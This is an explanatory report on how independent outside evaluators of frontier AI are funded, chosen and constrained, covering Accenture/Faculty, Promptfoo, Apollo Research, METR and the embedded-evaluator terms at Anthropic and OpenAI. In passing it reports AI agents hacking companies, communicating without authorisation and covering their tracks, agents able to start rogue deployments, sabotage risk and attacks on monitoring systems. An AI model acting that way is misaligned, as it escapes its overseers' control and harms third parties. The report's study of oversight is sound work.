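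That September Anthropic chose Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Faculty in the lead. Their staff are to red-team Anthropic's models (deliberately try to make them misbehave), assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1bn over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for its work.

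The two companies were already close business partners. In December 2025 they announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice to bring Anthropic's Claude models to Accenture's clients. About 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, and tens of thousands of its developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic called this its largest deployment ever. The companies also agreed to develop products together and invest jointly in a "Claude Center of Excellence" inside Accenture. They have since launched a cybersecurity platform, Cyber.AI, which Accenture advertises on its partnership page. The day after Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out its overlap with the business partnership in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

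Rule 2-01 would allow Anthropic's payment for the evaluation itself, as a fee for professional services. It might also allow Accenture's use of Claude Code as an ordinary consumer purchase if Accenture paid the usual price, but Accenture has a business group named after Anthropic, which suggests a closer relationship than an ordinary consumer's.

The joint products and the shared investment would break the SEC's auditor independence rules because they are direct business relationships, even if they bring in only a little of Accenture's revenue. Faculty is a specialist business within a much larger company, but that would not change the result, because the SEC's definition of an audit firm includes the firm's parents and subsidiaries.

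Accenture would do much better on fee dependence. It reported revenue of about $70bn in its 2025 financial year. Even if Anthropic paid it the entire $1bn, that would come to $200m a year, or about 0.3% of revenue, against the IESBA's threshold of 15%. Losing that income would barely affect Accenture, whereas a small non-profit might have to close if it lost its main client. Parts of the group could be more dependent, however. Anthropic's money may matter a great deal to Faculty, and the staff of the Business Group depend on Claude for their work.

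Any bias is therefore likely to favour Anthropic, even if Anthropic threatens no one. Accenture makes money by helping companies adopt Claude. If its evaluators reported that Claude's safeguards were weak, its consultants would have to explain the report to clients deciding whether to buy.

There are things to be said for the choice. Anthropic argues that Accenture understands how businesses use AI in practice, which many research groups do not see. Accenture would also suffer if a model that it had tested and installed went badly wrong at a client, so it has good reason to look for faults. It does not rely on Claude alone either, since it had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a week before Anthropic's, as BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) notes. (That gives Accenture a commercial tie to Anthropic's competitor as well.)

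But Accenture could protect its clients without publishing the faults Faculty finds. It could report a weakness to Anthropic privately and wait for a repair, and the public would never learn of it. This makes Faculty's work more useful to Anthropic as advice than to outsiders as evidence, at least until Faculty's right to publish is settled. In October Anthropic told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators.

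On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". One of their minimum conditions, as quoted in The Straits Times, is that evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. Accenture does not meet this condition. Anthropic accepts that pooled or government money should pay for evaluation in the long term, but that would not solve this problem, because Accenture would still be selling Claude.

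### When a developer buys the evaluator

Promptfoo makes software for finding weaknesses in AI applications. Users write test prompts and describe the behaviour they expect. The software then runs the tests on one or more models and grades the answers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo*. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying the company. More than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used Promptfoo's tools. OpenAI planned to build them into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents at work, and to continue the free open-source version. By November Promptfoo was part of OpenAI, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026).

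OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo made it an affiliate, so outsiders can't count its results as independent confirmation. If its staff now report that an OpenAI model resists attack, the developer is evaluating its own product. A report that Claude does not resist attack would be a competitor's evaluation, possibly biased against Claude. The purchase may well make OpenAI's products safer, since testers inside the company can see more and get faults repaired sooner.

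Results from before the sale keep most of their value, because the people who produced them did not yet work for OpenAI. But a conflict of interest can begin before a sale is announced. Companies negotiate for weeks or months first, and founders may hope for a sale much earlier. During that time an evaluator has a reason not to embarrass its likely buyer, which a list of its shareholders would not reveal. The date when talks began would be more useful to readers than the announcement date, but companies seldom publish it. Without it, readers have reason to be wary of favourable findings from the last months before a sale.

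Promptfoo is a fairly mild case because it mainly supplies tools. Anyone can run its open-source code on any model and inspect how it grades the answers, and its developers were still releasing new versions in October 2026. However, OpenAI can influence which attacks they add and which run by default. A user who relied on the defaults might miss a weakness common in OpenAI's models. Running a second tool from another maker, such as Nvidia's garak, would reduce that risk. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, the loss would have been greater, because outsiders cannot repeat an assessment that requires access to unreleased models.

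Most of the other companies that Agent Security Index lists as buyers of red-teaming firms are not frontier developers. The security company Zscaler has bought SPLX, the software company Anaconda has bought Enkrypt AI, and the security company CrowdStrike has agreed to buy Dreadnode. Such sales do not put an evaluator under the control of a company whose models it tests, but they can create a conflict through the new owner's other business. Accenture was already Anthropic's partner when it completed its purchase of Faculty, so Faculty gained a tie to Anthropic through its new parent.

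### The four cases compared

| Evaluator and models | Tie | Likely direction of bias | What the parties disclosed | Would audit rules bar the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI on Meta's models | Meta owns 49% without votes and is a large customer; a Meta manager sits on Scale's board | For Meta and against its rivals | The stake, the lack of votes, the board seat and a recusal policy; Scale's 2025 statement does not cover its leaderboards | Yes, because the client owns part of the firm |
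| Goodfire on OpenAI's models | Anthropic bought shares in 2025; Goodfire may want more business from OpenAI | Against OpenAI from the shares; for OpenAI from the hope of business | The investment and the assessment, but not whether Anthropic has any control | Not automatically; it depends on the size of the stake and the rights attached |
| Faculty on Anthropic's models | Its parent, Accenture, helps clients adopt Claude and develops products with Anthropic | For Anthropic | The business partnership, the direct payment and the planned investment | Yes, because of the joint business |
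| Promptfoo on OpenAI's models | OpenAI owns it | For OpenAI and against its rivals | The purchase and the plans for the product, but not when talks began | Yes, since the purchase |

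## Market-rate fees or no fees at Apollo Research and METR

Many of the outside evaluators that test frontier models are small specialist groups, mostly non-profits, with no consulting business or large parent company to support them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the question of who should pay their staff was still open in October 2026. Two of the best-known evaluators take opposite approaches. Apollo Research, which focuses on whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, asks developers to pay the market rate. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, takes no money from developers.

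### Apollo's market rate

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that evaluators deserve fair pay for their work, as in larger and older industries. Apollo therefore generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value, at least until the field is mature enough for other arrangements to look promising. It refuses any fee that depends on its findings. It also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so the fee for the work should be the only money that passes between them.

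Apollo keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer out of that developer's evaluations. This matters more than in most fields because many experts on frontier AI hold shares in frontier AI companies, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

Fair market value is an arm's-length price, so requiring it prevents a developer from disguising a gift as an inflated fee. This rule works only alongside the ban on other grants, because without the ban a developer could pay the going rate for an evaluation, say $400,000, and give the evaluator another $500,000 as a research grant.

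Apollo's rules also match two of the strictest parts of the SEC's auditor independence rules, the bans on contingent fees and on investments by the client. Apollo has published no equivalent of other parts, such as the limits on selling a client other services and the cooling-off period for staff who leave to work for the client. It describes only some of its internal policy, so it may have rules on these too.

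Outsiders cannot easily check that a fee is fair, because no public list of prices exists for testing unreleased AI models. Developers' contracts may also keep the prices secret. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints extracts from its agreements with evaluators, including one under which the terms of the agreement are confidential. An evaluator that signed such an agreement could not publish its fee without OpenAI's permission.

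The small number of buyers also makes it risky for an evaluator to offend one of them, even if everyone can see the prices. In a market with hundreds of buyers, a seller that charges the market rate and loses a customer can sell the same hours to another for the same money. But only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Suppose an evaluator earns $10m a year in equal parts from five of them. Each supplies 20% of its income, above the accountants' 15% threshold. If one leaves, the evaluator cannot easily replace the $2m, because the other four are already customers.

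Even if every fee is fair, that customer is worth $10m over five years. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that when companies can shop around for an evaluator, evaluators have a reason to be lenient to win repeat business.

Apollo has not always behaved like a supplier afraid of losing a customer. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly accused OpenAI of withholding access it had promised Apollo for an assessment. OpenAI disputes this. Few suppliers would publicly criticise a big customer in the middle of a contract. But the complaint was about the conditions of Apollo's work, so it is weaker evidence of how Apollo would handle an unwelcome finding.

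### METR's donations and free tokens

METR is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also turns down donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. METR reasons that independent funding lets it pursue the research it considers most promising and helps keep that research accurate.

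Under this policy, METR still received funding commitments of about $71m in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. A less famous evaluator might not raise that much, and would then have to charge developers or do less work. Donors can also have ties to developers, so METR's policy shifts part of the independence problem from fees to donations.

METR accepts free use of developers' models, which it describes as "significant free tokens", but does not count it as funding. (Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers usually measure and bill for the use of a model.) OpenAI, by contrast, lists credits for using its models as a form of compensation, alongside direct payment. It offers compensation to all its outside assessors because it wants the field to have enough money to last, though some decline. It states that no payment ever depends on the results.

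Accountants would agree with OpenAI here, because IAS 24, the accounting standard on related-party disclosures, also covers free services. METR therefore counts as funded by the companies that supply it, though it is less dependent on them than an evaluator that relies on fees.

Free tokens that METR spends on testing the supplier's own model hardly benefit METR, because they are a cost of the test. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, and would otherwise have to pay for them. If a developer withdrew them, METR's running costs would rise. METR doesn't state what the tokens are worth, and a yearly figure for each developer would help readers judge how much they matter.

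| | Apollo Research | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for an evaluation | Fair market value, whatever the result | None |
| Other money from developers | No grants or investments from organisations it evaluates | No company funding, and no donations from frontier companies' staff |
| Free use of models | Not mentioned separately in its published rules | Accepted, including for general research and engineering |
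| What an annoyed developer could withdraw | Future contracts and access | Free tokens and access |

### What developers controlled in METR's reviews

METR's work between October 2025 and May 2026 suggests that it had less freedom than one would expect if developers influenced evaluators mainly through money.

In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain it to a dangerous level of ability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review its method, but would consider only recommendations that concerned its testing for catastrophic risks and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR published a summary of its review in October 2025. It did not assess the model's abilities as a whole, or whether OpenAI should release it. METR made 17 recommendations,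 and OpenAI reported adopting nine.

METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI asked for one material edit. It had METR remove a comparison of OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft, because it considers drafts confidential. METR had used the comparison to describe how OpenAI responded when METR urged it to give clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

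METR states that its conclusions did not change, but the edit removed evidence about the only one of the six recommendations it had marked as highly urgent that it did not count OpenAI as having implemented. METR did disclose the edit and OpenAI's reason for it, and it put a note about the approval process at the top of the summary, so readers can at least see where something is missing.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first of five such reviews by November 2026. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage anything important. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it considered several of the supporting claims weak. It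 also noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic had missed in its assessment, and suspected there might be more.

The review that followed in May was harsher. It covered the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. A central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance of less than 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 40%.

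Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer, and Anthropic asked them to clarify what they had meant. Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never directly answered the question. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on this evidence alone. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

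According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, its agreement with Anthropic gave the company a general veto over publication and the right to redact sensitive information. Anthropic used neither. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

This is good evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on for access, and some evidence that Anthropic will tolerate the criticism. But in both of these 2026 reviews, METR criticised the argument and accepted the conclusion. An honest evaluator would do the same for a low-risk model, but so would a timid one that wanted to sound rigorous without causing trouble. In METR's favour, anyone can check part of its reason for accepting the conclusion, because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months. A harder test would be a review that rejected Anthropic's conclusion while Anthropic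 still had a veto.

Two features of the process reduced the danger of the veto. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have known to ask why if no review had appeared. METR also published two versions of the review, one of the report as Anthropic had written it and one that accounted for the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. The missing survey answer counts as a significant issue in the original version but not in the updated one. Readers can compare the two to see how much of the improvement came from changes to Anthropic's text.

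Even so, neither this review nor the one for OpenAI would meet the standard for meaningful independence in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The standard requires, at a minimum, that an evaluator have full editorial control, no significant commercial ties, and no payments that depend on the outcome. METR took no fee from either company, but it did not have full editorial control.

### The Frontier Risk Report

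Later in May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, about the danger that AI agents inside a developer might deliberately cause harm there. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how they used those models.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents at these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. None of the four companies would have chosen these findings as publicity, so the process did not prevent METR from reaching an uncomfortable conclusion.

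The companies kept some control over what the public saw. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then decide what non-public evidence of its own METR was allowed to publish. No company had editorial control over the public report, but any could withdraw from the exercise without METR announcing it. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had shaped the process.

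A company's right to approve the evidence in a report is likely to make the report too reassuring, because the company has more reason to release facts that make it look careful than facts that embarrass it. METR could still state an alarming conclusion, but it might have to leave out its best evidence, which would make the conclusion easier for a sceptical reader to dismiss.

A right to leave silently can do more damage, because it affects which companies appear at all. If six companies join such an exercise and the two with the worst results drop out, the published report covers only the other four. Every sentence in it may be true, but a reader who takes those four as typical will think the industry is safer than it is. Readers can guard against this only if they know how many companies started. The Frontier Risk Report gave weaker protection here than the review of Anthropic's risk report,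 where everyone could know from the start that a review was under way.

METR may have had good reasons to accept these terms. Competing companies had little reason to let one outsider examine them all at once, and being able to withdraw easily probably made agreeing less risky. In return, METR could study several companies' internal models together, and it reached its main conclusion without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects. A stricter agreement might have produced a more trustworthy report on one or two companies, or no report.

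### Why refusing fees was not enough

METR made these concessions although no developer was paying it for its work. It still needed access from the companies. An evaluator that studies unreleased models can get them only from the developer, which decides each time whether to share them and on what terms. This access dependence gives an evaluator that hopes to come back for the next model a reason to accept a narrow scope or a right of approval, and to avoid a quarrel that might lose it the next invitation.

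Access can be harder to replace than money. If a donor leaves, METR has time to look for another because it has $71m in commitments, but no one else can supply Anthropic's internal documents if Anthropic stops sharing them. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article in favour of compulsory verification, describes METR, Apollo and a third evaluator, Transluce, as groups that "survive on whatever access they can negotiate".

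An evaluator's dependence on the developer for access is also harder to spot than a bribe or a biased score, because the evaluator doesn't have to write anything false. It can agree not to investigate a question, or leave out evidence that the developer considers confidential, and each concession may be reasonable on its own. Readers therefore need to know the terms of an evaluation as well as its findings.

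Apollo depends on access too. A recruitment post, *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals*, tells applicants that Apollo chooses its own research agenda and what it publishes. Yet OpenAI reviews and approves what its outside assessors publish, whether or not they accept payment. It names Apollo's report on its o1 model and METR's on GPT-5 side by side as examples of work that came out after such a review. OpenAI describes the purpose as protecting confidential information and checking facts, but the contract extract simply requires its written approval. (Apollo also withholds some details on its own initiative when it thinks that publishing them would be dangerous, so not every gap in its reports is a developer's doing.)

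Kalkar and colleagues, who work for evaluation organisations, take a similar view of the whole field, arguing that the developer controls the terms whether it volunteers for an evaluation or pays for one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that, before the field grows much larger, it move away from direct financial dependence on the companies under review. METR has already done most of this, and its record gives an idea of which problems would remain.

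Developers also need evaluators, which limits their power over them. Only a few outsiders have the skill and reputation to make a favourable report worth having, and a public refusal from one of them would be embarrassing. METR's position has improved. It described its early work with developers, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, as informal pilots without formal commitments on access. By October 2026 Anthropic had given up any veto over METR's findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR's refusal of fees may have helped, because an evaluator that doesn't need a developer's money can more easily walk away from a bad agreement. METR's growing fame and the political pressure on Anthropic that autumn could explain the change just as well.

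Two organisations are too few to show how fees affect findings. Apollo and METR study different questions, and often different models, so if one wrote harsher reports, its funding might not be the reason. A better test would compare many evaluators, or one evaluator's work for developers that paid it and for developers that did not. METR's gpt-oss review does show that forgoing fees is not enough to make an evaluator independent. METR charged OpenAI nothing, but OpenAI still set the scope and had a passage removed.

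## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's reviews depended on what a developer agreed to show it each time. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began arranging for outside evaluators to work inside the companies for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and some staff. Embedded evaluators can look for problems that the company has not noticed or has not mentioned. But the company still chooses them, and its contract with them determines whom they can question and what they can publish.

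### The incidents and pledges behind the new arrangements

During the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked into companies, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The most serious attack was on the software company Hugging Face. Nobody could have reconstructed this attack by testing OpenAI's public products, but OpenAI let the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of it.

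On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down. He also proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would follow. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

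Both companies also signed an agreement at the White House, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, to conduct independent evaluations. ITPro reports that OpenAI calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and describes its own commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". That description does not specify who counts as independent, who picks the evaluator or what the evaluator may publish. Read loosely, it would cover a short review of one safeguard by a firm that OpenAI chose. Altman's pledge was more demanding, because anyone can compare an evaluator's access with an employee's.

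The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on terms. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

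### Anthropic's three tiers of access

Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- First-tier evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on these terms, the chapter on chemical and biological weapons.
- Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can challenge them in public.
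- Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights, and their access is close to an employee's. METR was the only one when Anthropic announced the scheme.

Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. The METR staff cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

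Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, which include the same three kinds of information. METR can tell readers what kind of information was redacted and whether it thinks the redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the content.

METR previously had much weaker rights. Five days after the announcement, it published a review it had agreed to write under the old terms, covering another part of the August risk report, on misaligned behaviour. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the review and redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review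 relatively lightweight, so this is little evidence of how Anthropic would treat a deeper one.

Narrow categories can still cover important evidence. A model's architecture is a trade secret, but it can also affect safety, since some designs would let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read. If Anthropic adopted such a design, METR might see the effects on the model's behaviour without being able to examine or publish the cause.

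METR's right to object also helps only if METR uses it, and an evaluator that wants to keep working inside Anthropic has a reason not to object to a borderline redaction.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The inspectors may have similar daily access, but a bank cannot choose or remove them, and the regulator they work for can order the bank to change. Anthropic chose METR, which cannot order it to do anything.

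The tiers also give evaluators an incentive to please Anthropic. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. Extending trust gradually is reasonable, but SecureBio now stands to gain from a review that Anthropic likes, and Anthropic must approve that review. Auditors are not allowed to accept fees that depend on their findings, and moving an evaluator up a tier because of its findings would raise a similar concern. Anthropic could reduce this concern by publishing in advance what an evaluator must do to move up.

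Anthropic expects its evaluators to be independent as well as competent. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, independence means, for example, not owning shares in the developer or receiving funding from it. METR meets these criteria, except that it receives free tokens. Accenture, whose subsidiary Faculty is another of Anthropic's chosen evaluators, would not meet them if "funding" includes the fees Anthropic pays it.

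### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, between Altman's pledge and OpenAI's first agreements, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had said wrong or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking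 intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI said all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "significant breach of trust". It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, as Mowshowitz relays from the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October, urging it to keep working with outsiders and to protect open discussion between them and its staff. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations.

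It is unclear from these statements who is right. OpenAI did not describe the breach in enough detail for outsiders to judge it, and the researchers may not know everything OpenAI's investigation found. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may enforce a genuine rule more readily against employees who have become inconvenient.

Even if OpenAI was justified, the episode makes an evaluator's job harder. Employees can talk freely only if they know which conversations could get them fired, and Korbak says he never learned which of his did. Some of his former colleagues may decide that it is safest to say nothing, so an evaluator could have every permission it asked for and still learn very little from them.

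Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to pull back from METR, but OpenAI did not break off the relationship. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. In November OpenAI signed a further agreement with METR, though for less than METR had proposed.

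### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz quotes the terms from OpenAI and the assessors.

Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions its staff could not assess.

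METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at a task. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. It had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and asked to analyse internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as its example. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. The two organisations have agreed in principle to a second assessment that will examine OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on what it will cover.

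Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check whether its trained models are aligned. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A follow-up of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027, with more access and information on how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire, in which OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has invested, will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

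Apollo's published terms include a list of employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This lets OpenAI direct assessors to the people who know the subject and control its secrets. It also means that an employee cannot quietly report a problem through Apollo.

Under a separate rule, Apollo may publish information from conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in August. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's logs, it needs no attestation. If it does not have those logs, it must ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it cannot repeat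 what the engineer said.

Such a rule makes sense because employees misremember things, and a report that relied on gossip would be unfair to OpenAI and misleading to everyone else. An attestation also makes OpenAI answerable for a statement that later turns out to be false. But the rule gives OpenAI the most power over facts that nobody wrote down, which are often what an evaluator conducts interviews to find. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal is therefore essential. It would be more useful if Apollo also published the number of attestations it asked for, because three refusals out of four requests would mean something different from three out of a hundred.

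OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. That restriction will be hard to enforce, since almost any damaging fact about an unreleased model is also confidential. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. OpenAI can also limit what Apollo sees for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. Such a limit can matter more than a redaction, because Apollo cannot tell readers what was in records it never saw.

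| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Close to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment staff | Redactions in defined categories, which METR may dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Narrower than METR's | Anthropic must approve publication |
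| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Attestation for interview material; redaction of confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Versions of the model, and training, test and monitoring records from that run | Scope narrower than METR proposed |
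| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Selected models, test results, safety documents and researchers | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Inner workings of models during training | Internal workings of models in training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

Critics said these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She asked readers to imagine an employee working under such rules. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The three dismissed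 researchers argued that the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni recalled that in his last week he saw outside auditors haggling over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to after Altman's public commitment.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask OpenAI for statements about things they have learned informally. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for safety claims.

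The lack of a standard explains why OpenAI might start cautiously, but not why it offered less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier. Anthropic's terms were also public by then, so OpenAI had an example of access closer to an employee's. The agreements could still produce valuable work. For example, if Apollo wants to know what the training rewarded, it could learn more from an unreleased model's training records than from a year of Slack messages. But an evaluator would need a broader task to find out whether OpenAI ignored a warning or broke its own rules.

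According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI linked the November agreements to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If the accord requires only independent assessments of safety controls, the agreements plausibly meet it. The agreements do not provide employee-like access in any ordinary sense.

### METR's assessment of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research

On 5 November METR published a study of whether AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. If it is, each generation of models could help build the next one sooner, and safety measures would have less time to keep up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October, about 11 weeks. The project therefore began before Anthropic announced its three tiers, and Anthropic treats it as separate from them.

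METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of the computing power used in training, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of the process, in which two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently, collected and analysed data, and gave feedback. METR believed that nobody at Anthropic knew more about measuring the speed-up.

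Such help makes errors less likely, but it also means Anthropic's staff prepared some of the evidence METR used to judge Anthropic. Months of close work can also create personal ties, and an evaluator may start hoping for a job at the company. Auditors have cooling-off rules for some moves of this kind, and the AEF-1 standard for AI evaluators includes a question about employment.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its main published measure was Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It attributed about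 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. On these estimates, the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

These estimates could be wrong because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on harder ones, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company as much.

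METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

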